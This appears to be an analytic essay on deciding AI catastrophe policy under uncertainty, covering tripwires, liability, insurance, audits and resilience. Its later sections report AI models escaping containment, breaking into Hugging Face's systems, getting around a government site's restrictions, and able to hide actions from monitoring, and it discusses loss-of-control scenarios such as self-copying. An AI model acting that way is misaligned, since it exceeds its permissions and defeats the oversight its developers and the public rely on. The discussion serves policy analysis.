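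A policy needs more justification if it imposes a greater burden or if the burden falls on only some people. Their example is a limit on open releases, in which a company publishes a model for anyone to download. The limit would burden the people and companies who benefit from open models in order to reduce a speculative risk. Preparing for job losses needs less justification because less is at stake. The argument doesn't apply to a company that holds back its own model because of a hunch, since the company coerces nobody.

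Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not restrict AI development, and should choose policies that do some good even if the risk is negligible. In their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they add that if AI turns out to resemble earlier technologies, drastic measures against superintelligence would make problems such as inequality much worse.

Supporters of this argument treat the absence of restrictions as neutral. But a catastrophe would kill people who never agreed to the risk, and protecting people from dangers others impose on them is an old and widely accepted reason for laws. The belief that the risk is too small to act on is also controversial. Supporters can answer that only a ban needs special justification, because a ban coerces people and inaction doesn't. That answer is convincing for small harms, but much less so when everyone could die.

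Societies also place the burden of proof differently for different products. A drug company must show that a new drug is safe before selling it, and Narayanan and Kapoor agree that governments must regulate AI where its uses have serious consequences. The drug company can run a trial to meet its burden, but no trial can test whether AI would cause human extinction. Neither side of the AI dispute could therefore meet a demanding burden of proof, so the side that bears it will lose the dispute.

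Requiring that a policy help even if the risk is negligible would rule out any measure whose only benefit is preventing an AI catastrophe, however little it cost. Fire insurance would fail the same test, because a household that never has a fire gets nothing back for its premiums. A commenter on the essay asked whether policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Policies that met both requirements would be hard to oppose, but there may not be enough of them to prevent a catastrophe.

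### Ignorance on both sides

The same reader raised a more serious problem. Narayanan and Kapoor say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction, but they defer their argument for this to a later essay. If nobody can estimate that risk, it is hard to see how anyone could be confident that a policy increases it. Their claim would be easier to defend if it were only that restrictions do ordinary harm, such as delaying useful products. They would then have to weigh a fairly well-known harm against a poorly known danger, which requires at least a rough idea of how large the danger is.

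Waiting for better evidence is also a choice, and can be a bad one if the evidence comes slowly. Cotra (2026), in *Science and speculation*, compares science to a court that throws out rumours even when they are informative. Excluding such evidence slows everyone down, but it helps people who began with different beliefs to agree in the end. In 1896, the chemist Svante Arrhenius estimated how much the Earth would warm from carbon dioxide produced by human activity, and scientists took about eighty years to reach anything like a consensus.

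Cotra is far more worried about AI than Narayanan and Kapoor are, but has more sympathy for their essay than most people who share that worry. Cotra thinks that if governments relied less on established science, they would be more likely to ban vaccines than to write careful rules for AI. This is perhaps the best reason to accept Narayanan and Kapoor's standard, because it holds even if the risk from AI is high.

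But Cotra also thinks that science's cautious rules have "a serious chance of getting us killed", because AI changes faster than researchers can study it. For example, in a 2025 trial by METR, AI tools from early that year seemed to make software developers slightly slower. When METR tried to study tools from late 2025, the experiment broke down because developers dropped out or switched tasks to avoid doing their normal work without AI.

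Cotra still hopes that scientists will agree in time to support serious technical standards, because they now have thousands of public examples of AI agents lying, cheating and working around safeguards. Researchers can collect such examples without waiting for a disaster. The examples are good evidence that AI systems misbehave, but much weaker evidence that this misbehaviour could kill a tenth of humanity.

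### Precautions that make the worst case worse

A restriction can reduce the average harm and still make an extreme event more likely. Suppose ten AI suppliers serve 100 hospitals each, and each supplier has an independent 1% chance per year of a fault that takes down all its hospitals' systems. On average, ten hospitals a year lose their systems, but the chance of all 1,000 losing them in the same year is practically zero. Now suppose a strict licensing law leaves only one supplier, with a 0.5% chance of such a fault. The average falls to five hospitals a year, but all 1,000 fail together about once in 200 years. Precautions have caused simultaneous failures before. The faulty CrowdStrike update, which crashed computers at many companies at once, was for security software they had installed to protect themselves.

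A single licensed developer would also be an attractive target for spies and saboteurs, and whoever controlled it could become very powerful. These are good objections to rules that reduce the number of suppliers. But companies might all choose the same model even without a law, and a rule that applied only to the largest developers could help their smaller rivals.

Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne make a stranger argument in *AI Safety*, which assumes that AI is extremely dangerous. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and asks for chalk when she is four feet off the ground. The chalk would help her climb higher but wouldn't prevent the fall, so with it she could die instead of breaking a few bones.

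Cappelen and colleagues' argument about AI has three main premises. The first is that AI will sooner or later fail badly, meaning it will directly cause at least 10,000 deaths. The second is that the more powerful AI is when it first fails this way, the worse the outcome will be. The third is that safety measures delay the first such failure until AI is more powerful. Anyone who accepts all three should apparently oppose safety measures. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle and ask readers which premise they would reject.

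Much depends on how good the safety measures are and whether the dangerous period ever ends. Suppose that a failure in the first year would do one unit of harm, and that this figure grows by 20% a year. Multiplying the harm in each year by the chance that the first failure happens then, and adding up the results, gives the expected harm:

| Chance of failure each year | Expected harm if the danger never ends | Expected harm if the danger ends after ten years |
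|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.25 | 1.2 |
| 25% | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 5% | infinite | 1.0 |
| 1% | infinite | 0.2 |

Cappelen and colleagues argue that if the danger never ends, better safety makes the expected first failure worse. If the danger ends after ten years, perhaps because researchers find a reliable way to control powerful AI, mediocre safety measures still make things worse, but very good ones prevent most of the harm.

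Cappelen and colleagues doubt that safety measures can become reliable enough. They argue that every safety measure depends at some point on fallible people, that damage can be done without the precision near-perfect reliability requires, and that even if safety and danger grew at the same rate, chance fluctuations would eventually put danger ahead. These reasons are plausible, but they don't establish how reliable safety measures could become. Airliners became both more powerful and much safer, though a single crash kills hundreds of people at most.

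It can also be a mistake to judge a policy by the first failure alone. Cappelen and colleagues give the example of a terrorist who plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000, then a city of 400,000. If the police can save only the village, they should, even though the first successful attack will then be fifteen times deadlier. Cappelen and colleagues accept this, but say the case of AI is complicated because an early disaster might lead people to prevent later ones.

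Even if the argument is sound, it doesn't support leaving AI unrestricted, since a bystander could also stop the climber from climbing. Cappelen and colleagues leave open whether governments should ban some AI research or restrict hardware. *AI Safety Research Only Enables the Dangers of Runaway Superintelligence*, an opinion article in Scientific American, calls for a halt to development. The argument is therefore a bigger problem for companies that treat their safety work as a reason to keep building than for governments that want to stop them.

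### The public argument of 2026

Forecasts of extinction became a mainstream subject in September 2026, after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI would kill everyone within a decade at over 10%. People often call such a figure a "p(doom)", short for "probability of doom". Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* (2026) reported that the researcher Paul Christiano, who had long expected AI to develop fairly gradually and become safe, now saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control in the very near term. *Driverless* (Wells, 2026) recounts that in November Christiano told an audience in Toronto that the risk of an AI takeover within three years was high.

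Others thought the alarm was misplaced. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, dismissed extinction by 2030 as a fantasy and argued that constant attention to it had made things worse when AI was already doing real harm. The psychologist Steven Pinker argued that intelligence isn't a single quantity that can keep growing, because any system is good at some problems and bad at others. Alexander (2026), in *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, replied that GPT-6 is plainly more intelligent than GPT-3, and that nobody has a good argument for why progress should stop just below the human level. Alexander is right that Pinker underestimated how fast language models would improve. But as with the XPT's superforecasters, we can infer little from that mistake about how dangerous more capable models would be.

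Christiano declined to give a number in Toronto. *Whatever the Odds* (Henry 2026) quotes him as saying that the danger is plausible enough to prepare for whether its probability is 5%, 50% or 90%. Henry agrees, and thinks the odds should affect how much society spends on understanding AI but not whether it tries to. This argument is convincing for research, which could be worthwhile at any of those probabilities, but less so for a ban. A ban might make sense at 50% but not at 0.38%, the superforecasters' estimate for extinction by 2100.

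The mathematician Timothy Gowers used similar reasoning to decide what to do himself. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), he explains that he joined the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute because he didn't know how worried to be and wanted as many people as possible to think seriously about it. He calculates that if mathematicians could reduce the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points, they would save over eight million lives on average. The calculation doesn't show that mathematicians could achieve this, but the legitimacy argument doesn't apply to his decision, because a mathematician who changes subject doesn't restrict anyone's freedom.

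*We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (Irving, 2026) goes much further and calls for a pause in AI development now. Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK's AI Security Institute, puts the chance that superhuman AI kills everyone at about 50%. He says that he isn't claiming precision, and that the figure reflects how many basic disagreements remain unresolved. But unresolved disagreement alone doesn't justify treating extinction and survival as equally likely. We give heads and tails equal odds because a coin's two sides are similar, and ignorance about AI provides no comparable reason. Irving's case for acting before the experts agree doesn't depend on the 50% figure, however. He thinks they won't agree until it is too late to change course, which would be a serious problem even if the risk were 5%.

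Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, doubts that exchanging estimates of the probability of AI catastrophe helps anyone decide what to do. People also make predictions to start conversations, get attention or build a reputation, and talk about AI extinction can distract them from nuclear war and pandemics. Harford describes planners at a mainframe computer company who carefully forecast the world's demand for computing power. Even with a perfectly accurate figure, they couldn't have learned from it that people would want laptops and games consoles. A correct 10% forecast of an AI catastrophe could be just as unhelpful, because a government couldn't use it to decide whether to worry more about engineered viruses or about losing control of AI agents.

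Economists were also debating AI, mostly its economic effects. Lichtenberg (2026), in *'We are driving in the fog'*, reported that more than 200 of them, including 16 Nobel laureates, wanted urgent action despite how little they knew. Clark Center Forum's *AI Risks* (2026) opened with p(doom) before turning to a poll of finance experts about AI investment. Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* reported that one of these experts, Steve Kaplan, thought AI investment probably did put the economy at risk, but that the expected benefits made the gamble very favourable. Someone can therefore accept that AI poses a real risk without wanting to restrict it. That position is easier to defend for a financial crash than for extinction, because economies recover from crashes.

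### When it pays to wait

According to a lecture from the Australian Treasury (2026), economists neglect extinction partly because their standard tools suit small changes and risks that they can price. But economists also have a tool for irreversible choices. In *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area. Development would destroy the wilderness permanently, while a planner who waits can still build later. If the planner expects better information, keeping the choice open has extra value, even if the planner is indifferent to risk.

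Suppose that deploying an AI system brings a gain of 10 but has a 10% chance of causing an irreversible loss of 100. Deploying it now has an expected value of 10 − 10 = 0. Waiting cuts the gain to 8. If the delay reveals whether the system is dangerous, the developer can deploy it only if it is safe, which is worth 0.9 × 8 = 7.2. If the delay reveals nothing, deploying afterwards is worth 8 − 10 = −2. Other ways of learning give different results:

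| What the developer does | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Deploys now | 0 |
| Waits and finds out for certain whether the system is dangerous | 7.2 |
| Waits for a test that catches half of dangerous systems and never gives a false alarm | 2.6 |
| Waits, learns nothing and deploys anyway | −2 |
| Tries the system on a tenth of users first, with any harm limited to them | 6.5 |
| Runs the same trial, but any harm spreads to everyone | −2.5 |
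| Deploys now and can withdraw a dangerous system at a total loss of 10 | 8 |

In the two trials, the developer immediately gets a tenth of the original gain, finds out whether the system is dangerous, and gets nine tenths of the delayed gain if the system is safe.

Waiting for a test can be better than deploying now even if the test misses most dangerous systems. If it has no false alarms, it needs to catch only about 22% of them. But false alarms matter a lot. A test that catches half of dangerous systems but also rejects half of safe ones provides no information, and waiting for it is worth −1.

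A forecast can also be imprecise and still support a decision, if all the believable estimates are on the same side of the threshold for waiting. If waiting would reveal whether the loss would occur, it is better than deploying now whenever the chance of the loss is above about 2.2%. (That figure comes from invented gains and losses, so its closeness to the expert panel's 2% is a coincidence.) Anyone whose estimate is in Christiano's range of 5% to 90% should wait, and someone who puts the chance at 0.4% should not. When believable estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as they often do for AI, the choice depends on which forecasters to trust.

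Daron Acemoglu and Todd Lensman applied this kind of reasoning to AI in *Regulating Transformative Technologies* (2023). In their model, society learns about the dangers over time, so it should adopt the technology gradually at first and usually speed up later. If the possible damage is large and grows with the technology's productivity, faster progress is a reason to adopt it more slowly, because a disaster would do more damage.

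Joshua Gans reached a different conclusion in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption* (2024) by changing the assumption about how society learns. If people discover harms mainly by using AI, delaying adoption also delays that discovery. This generally favours faster adoption, especially if people can reverse it. Both conclusions can be right for different harms. People have learned a lot about chatbots that invent facts by using them, but nobody can safely learn this way about a system that might cause extinction.

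The value of a pause therefore depends on what people would learn during it. Irving claims that the main disagreements won't be settled in time. Unless a pause would give researchers time to settle them, that is a problem for his own proposal, because society would face the same choice later, with some of the benefits lost. If scientists can reach a consensus, as Cotra hopes, a temporary pause looks more useful, although researchers might find it harder to study the most dangerous systems if nobody built them. Osborne and Barez (2026), in *Flying blind into the AI age*, call for better tools to measure the safety of advanced AI, and such tools would make both a pause and a limited trial more informative.

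Waiting can also do irreversible harm, because people can die before a cure arrives. But a delay of known length does limited harm, and a government can end it early. Whether a mistaken deployment can be undone depends on the system. A hospital can learn from using a scheduling program and switch it off if it's faulty, so Gans's argument for speed applies well there. But a company can't recall a model after publishing its weights, and people might be unable to switch off a system that could resist them. For such systems, anything learned after release may come too late to help, so the case for deploying them depends on what researchers can find out beforehand.

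## Policies that depend less on the forecast

Governments will probably have to choose a policy before forecasters agree on how likely a catastrophe is. Governments can compare how each policy would do in many possible futures, choose one that does tolerably well in most of them, and change it as they learn more. Researchers call this decision-making under deep uncertainty. For example, a flood planner who doesn't know how far the sea will rise can build a modest dyke on a base wide enough for a taller one, and decide in advance at which sea level to raise it.

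### Planning without ranking the risks

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (Mengesha, Collins and colleagues, 2026) argues that governments mostly plan for AI crises by ranking risks by likelihood and impact, then preparing for the ones at the top. An influenza pandemic topped the UK's list from 2008 to 2020, but the plans did not account for a disease that people without symptoms could spread, such as COVID-19.

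The UK's National Security Risk Assessment also leaves out emerging risks more than two years away and risks less likely than 1 in 100,000 a year. An AI catastrophe would easily pass the likelihood test if the government believed the expert panel's forecast of 2% by 2050, which is about 1 in 1,200 a year. The two-year limit is the bigger problem, because the AI models' forecasts put most of the danger in the 2030s and 2040s, and by the time a danger is two years away, it may be too late to pass laws and train people.

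Mengesha and colleagues start from the capabilities a government would need. Suppose an unreleased AI model copies itself onto rented cloud computers. Officials can ask who would notice, which agency would take charge, and what legal powers it would need to shut the computers down, without estimating how likely the scenario is. The team wrote a library of such scenarios about loss of control, concentration of power, biological attacks and cyberattacks. To make the scenarios as varied as possible, they systematically changed features such as whether anyone intended the harm.

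They then rated how much each government capability would help in each scenario, and compared the capabilities under five decision rules. One rule favours capabilities that help in many scenarios without doing much damage, and another counts only the worst scenarios. Mobilising institutions and acting jointly with other countries ranked at or near the top under most rules, so a government could start on those before agreeing on the odds or on how cautious to be. The exception was a rule that counts only capabilities able to stop a crisis. Mobilising institutions met that standard in 4% of scenarios, while containing an AI system already in use met it in 32%.

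These rankings are tentative, as the team acknowledges. It rated only 13 of 65 capabilities and did the rating itself. The mix of scenarios also acts as an implicit set of probabilities, because a library with many scenarios of one kind gives that kind more weight. The United States once planned around 15 national scenarios, 12 of which involved terrorism, and the resulting list of capabilities was also weighted toward terrorism.

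The method suits crises that a government can still respond to, such as a large cyberattack or a pandemic. It helps less against ruin, because some of the loss-of-control scenarios required 12 of the 13 capabilities at once, with no substitutes. A government that had built ten might be hardly better off than one that had built none.

### One table of losses

A small example shows how much a choice of policy can depend on the forecast. Suppose AI will turn out to be either benign or dangerous, and a government has three options. It can leave AI unrestricted, halt development, or require staged release, in which developers start with a few users and stop if tests or monitoring cross an agreed line, or tripwire. All the losses here are invented:

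| Policy | Loss if AI is benign | Loss if AI is dangerous | Expected loss at a 2% chance of danger | Expected loss at a 6% chance of danger | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 0 | 1,000 | 20 | 60 | 1,000 |
| Staged release with tripwires | 20 | 150 | 22.6 | 27.8 | 150 |
| Halt | 100 | 0 | 98 | 94 | 100 |

If p is the chance that AI is dangerous, the expected loss is 1,000p with no restriction, 20 + 130p with staged release, and 100 − 100p with a halt. No restriction therefore has the lowest expected loss when p is below 2.3%, staged release when p is between 2.3% and about 35%, and a halt when p is higher.

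The expert panel's 2% and the AI models' 6% fall on either side of the first line. A government that can't decide between them risks losing much more by choosing no restriction than by choosing staged release. Staged release loses 2.6 more than necessary if the right figure is 2%, while no restriction loses 32 more than necessary if it is 6%. The government should therefore choose staged release if it gives the higher forecast at least an 8% chance of being the right one.

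Someone who refuses to use probabilities can compare policies by regret, the extra loss from not having chosen the best policy for the world that turned out to be real. The minimax regret rule is to choose the policy whose largest regret is smallest. In this table that policy is the halt, with a largest regret of 100. But the rule gives the same answer whether the chance of danger is one in two or one in a billion, so someone first has to decide whether the dangerous world is plausible enough to include in the table. And if halting a benign technology caused a loss of 160 instead of 100, the rule would select staged release.

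The dividing lines also depend on the invented losses. If the loss from unrestricted dangerous AI were 1,200, the first line would fall to 1.9%, and both forecasts would support staged release. If the loss from staged release when AI is benign were 60, that line would rise to 6.6%, and both would support no restriction. The real forecasts also take expected precautions into account, so the chance of danger with no restrictions should be higher than the forecasts give.

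Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues that the risk from AI depends heavily on how people build and govern it, and rejects the picture of a dice roll with a set probability of disaster. If he is right, a policy can change that probability, p, as well as the losses.

The table looks very different when the loss is ruinous. The 150 can be read as a 15% chance that the tripwires fail and the whole loss of 1,000 follows. Suppose instead that the loss from dangerous AI is a million and the tripwires still fail 15% of the time. A halt is then best whenever the chance of danger is above about 0.05%. If that chance is 2%, staged release would beat a halt only if the tripwires failed less than about once in 250 times. But this comparison unrealistically favors a halt, because the zero in its row assumes that every developer in the world obeys it.

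### What a tripwire assumes

AI companies have their own tripwires, known as if-then commitments. The company commits to adding particular safeguards if a model shows a particular dangerous capability. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists such commitments, including promises to halt development if a worrying capability arrives before the safeguards are ready. These commitments are attractive because people who disagree about when a capability will arrive, or whether it ever will, can still agree on what to do if it does.

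But the line has to be far enough below the dangerous level. According to Trout and colleagues, the length of task that AI agents can complete on their own doubles roughly every four months. If a dangerous capability grew that fast and a company tested for it every six months, the capability could grow 2.8-fold between tests, so the line would have to be at about a third of the dangerous level. If the tests also detected only half of the model's real capability, the line would have to be below a fifth of that level. A capability that arrived all at once could pass the dangerous level between tests wherever the line was.

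The company also has to notice when a model crosses the line. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) warns that pre-release tests do nothing to catch a model that misbehaves during training or while staff are using it. OpenAI ran into a version of this problem in July 2026. Its *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a new model revealed kinds of failure that pre-deployment tests had missed, and that OpenAI paused access.

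Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists further ways a model could cross a threshold unnoticed: it might have stronger hidden abilities than the company believes, its abilities might change suddenly with scale, or it might recognise tests more often than the company thinks. If that happens, the safeguards it should trigger won't be put in place, and people may take the lack of an alarm as evidence that they aren't needed.

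Even a working tripwire depends on an effective response and a company willing to carry it out, and both have been in doubt in 2026.

### What happened to the commitments

Anthropic published the first version of its voluntary *Responsible Scaling Policy* in September 2023. In February 2026 it dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally. According to Mengesha and colleagues, version 3.0 makes any slowdown depend on rivals taking verifiable measures.

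The change is defensible, because if one company stops and the others don't, it loses its lead and the world may be hardly any safer. But a tripwire with this condition takes effect only when rivals are cautious too, which is when it is least needed. Anthropic had also issued four more versions of the policy by July. Some revisions may have been improvements, since the company was learning about the risks, but a policy that a company can revise whenever it likes doesn't constrain it much.

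Anthropic could still pause after dropping the commitment, and Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, reported on 30 November that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety measures could keep up. But a pause in release doesn't in itself limit training or internal use, and management can end it at will.

OpenAI's experience is better evidence that thresholds can change what a company does. In July 2026, during an internal security test, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI said in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that a forthcoming model, Astra, might also meet the "Critical" cybersecurity threshold in its safety framework. It announced that it had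 paused one kind of training for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run. It also extended its monitoring, which used roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity being monitored. In September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* confirmed that the model met the threshold and needed stronger safeguards.

The threshold therefore led to costly action. But Astra was the first model OpenAI placed at that level, so the break-in at Hugging Face happened before any model had officially reached it.

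In the next incident, on 20 September, an OpenAI research model found a gap in the controls on its training environment and used it to contact an outside chatbot. TechSpot's *OpenAI pauses training after a model escaped containment* (2026) reports that the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes and a person acknowledged it three minutes later. The automatic shutdown then failed, and the run went on for another two and a half hours until somebody stopped it by hand. The model was only trying to answer a research question, but if it had been copying itself elsewhere, that delay could have been far too long.

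OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October, and in November it described its new controls in *Managing frontier AI risk*. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (2026), a Japanese news report on the document, these models now train without internet access, and a central system can stop their output within 35 seconds. A model must pass one safety review before staff can use it outside the isolated environment and another before public release. If the evidence of safety is insufficient, OpenAI may stop training or withhold the model.

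OpenAI still largely decides how strong that evidence has to be. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, the company says structured safety arguments should come before any further training of this kind, but admits that it will be hard to make them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power.

Neither company can solve the problem of competition alone. Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) observed in August that both were slowing some of their work but neither was stopping. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* proposed a shared version of the tripwire. Developers would have to show that their safeguards were good enough before crossing each of a series of capability thresholds. The proposal doesn't say where the first threshold lies or what would count as passing. Downes (2026), in a commentary of the same title, read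 it as a fancy way of saying "there are no limits".

Tripwires suit harms that grow in visible steps, even very large harms. They can help prevent ruin only if they go off before the model is dangerous, and this record gives little reason to count on that.

### Making somebody pay

Liability law works without a government forecast. If a company has to pay for the harm it causes, it has a reason to estimate the risk itself and reduce it. But this incentive stops growing once the potential harm exceeds what the company is worth. Suppose a company worth $500 billion runs a 1% risk of doing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $50 billion, but the company can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is only $5 billion. It has no financial reason to spend more than that on removing the risk. The incentive to prevent extinction is even weaker, since nobody would be left to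 sue.

Insurance can strengthen liability because an insurer can demand safeguards before it sells cover. Insurers founded Underwriters Laboratories in 1894 to deal with the new hazards of electricity, and Trout and colleagues want the industry to build something similar for AI agents. They think companies could buy billions of dollars of cover by 2030 if insurers cooperate. General policies that don't mention AI now cover most of the risk, so insurers carry it without charging for it, and some have started to exclude it.

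Insurance depends on pooling risks. Suppose 10,000 customers each have an independent 1% chance of a $1 million claim this year. Expected claims are $100 million, with a standard deviation of about $10 million, so an insurer with $130 million will very rarely run out. Now suppose all the customers use the same AI model, and a fault in it causes all 10,000 to claim at once in one year out of 100. Expected claims are still $100 million, but the bill in the bad year is $10 billion, about 77 times what the insurer has. Signing up more customers doesn't help, because the bill grows as fast as the premiums. Trout and colleagues report that three companies provide the models behind more than 80% of deployments, so the real market is close to this example.

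If the tail is fat enough, pooling can fail to make each customer's share of the losses more predictable, even when the losses are independent. With a tail exponent α of 0.5 and no limit on claims, doubling the number of policies roughly quadruples the typical total loss, because a larger pool is more likely to contain an enormous loss. Each customer's typical share therefore roughly doubles. Insurers protect themselves by capping what each policy pays, but victims then bear any losses above the cap.

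For the largest losses, Trout and colleagues suggest that AI developers could set up a mutual (an insurer owned by its customers) or sell catastrophe bonds, whose investors lose their money if a specified disaster happens. A government could also promise to pay losses above a certain level. It would be wise to arrange this beforehand. Trout and colleagues warn that a disaster with about $100 billion in direct damage could cost several trillion dollars in lost output if it caused a slowdown and insurers suddenly withdrew. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the loss of terrorism cover halted construction projects and grounded aircraft.

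All of this is useful for losses up to perhaps a few trillion dollars. At the $10 million per life that American regulators use, 800 million deaths would come to $8 quadrillion, dozens of times the world's yearly output. No insurer or government could pay that, so insurance can reduce the risk of ruin only indirectly, by making companies fix faults that might have led to something worse.

### Reports and audits

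Several American states now require AI developers to disclose more to the authorities. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish safety frameworks and report serious incidents within 15 days, and it protects whistleblowers, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, covers developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue and gives them 72 hours to report. The maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million, less than 0.2% of a covered developer's annual revenue, so the threat of bad publicity may matter more than the fine. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) describes Illinois's SB 315 as the first state law to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

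These duties are fairly cheap, so they make sense across a wide range of forecasts. They also leave a lot to the companies' discretion. OpenAI wrote its *Frontier Governance Framework* with California's law and the EU's AI Act in mind. The framework covers models the company has released, but it covers internally used models only "in some cases". The model mainly responsible for the break-in at Hugging Face was an internal one that OpenAI didn't plan to release.

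Prompt reports would let other people fix the same weakness before it does more damage. TechSpot reports that an OpenAI agent got around restrictions on an Australian government health statistics site in June 2026, and that the authorities didn't hear about it until September. By late October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026), OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. But reports are less useful if the government can't act on them. Mengesha and colleagues point out that these reporting laws assume somebody in government can trace an incident to its cause, contain it and repair the damage, and they doubt that anyone can yet.

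Audits can find a fault before it causes an incident. Reuters also describes a review of OpenAI's monitoring by METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. The reviewers found several weaknesses, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI said it had fixed the weaknesses that affected its working safeguards, but the reviewers hadn't checked the fixes. The Illinois audits will therefore be of little use without follow-up visits to check that faults have been fixed.

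Reporting mainly deals with small and medium-sized failures, and gives no protection if the first failure can't be recovered from. Audits are more useful against ruin, because they can show that a tripwire doesn't work while there is still time to repair it. But auditors can only test for dangers they know how to look for.

### Limiting the damage

Resilience means reducing the harm from a disaster, whatever its cause. Hospitals can keep paper records and backup power, and governments can stockpile food and prepare to make vaccines quickly. In the earlier model of contagion, if each failed part brings down 0.9 further parts on average instead of 0.99, the average cascade shrinks from 100 parts to ten. Planners can work toward that reduction without knowing how often the first part fails, or whether an AI system, a criminal or a storm causes the failure.

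In *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, OpenAI argues that AI currently gives cyber defenders a temporary advantage, and proposes that governments help them find and repair weaknesses before powerful attack tools become widely available. OpenAI would gain from this, since it sells the AI that defenders would use. But the repairs would also stop ordinary criminals, so they would be worth making even if the forecasts of catastrophe proved far too high.

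Resilience can handle a wider range of harm than the other tools, from a local power cut to a pandemic, and it can help against some kinds of ruin. If an engineered disease spread around the world, civilisation's recovery could depend on stored food and fast vaccine production. Resilience is much less useful against a permanent loss of control, because a highly capable AI system, unlike a pathogen, might study the defences against it and plan a way round them.
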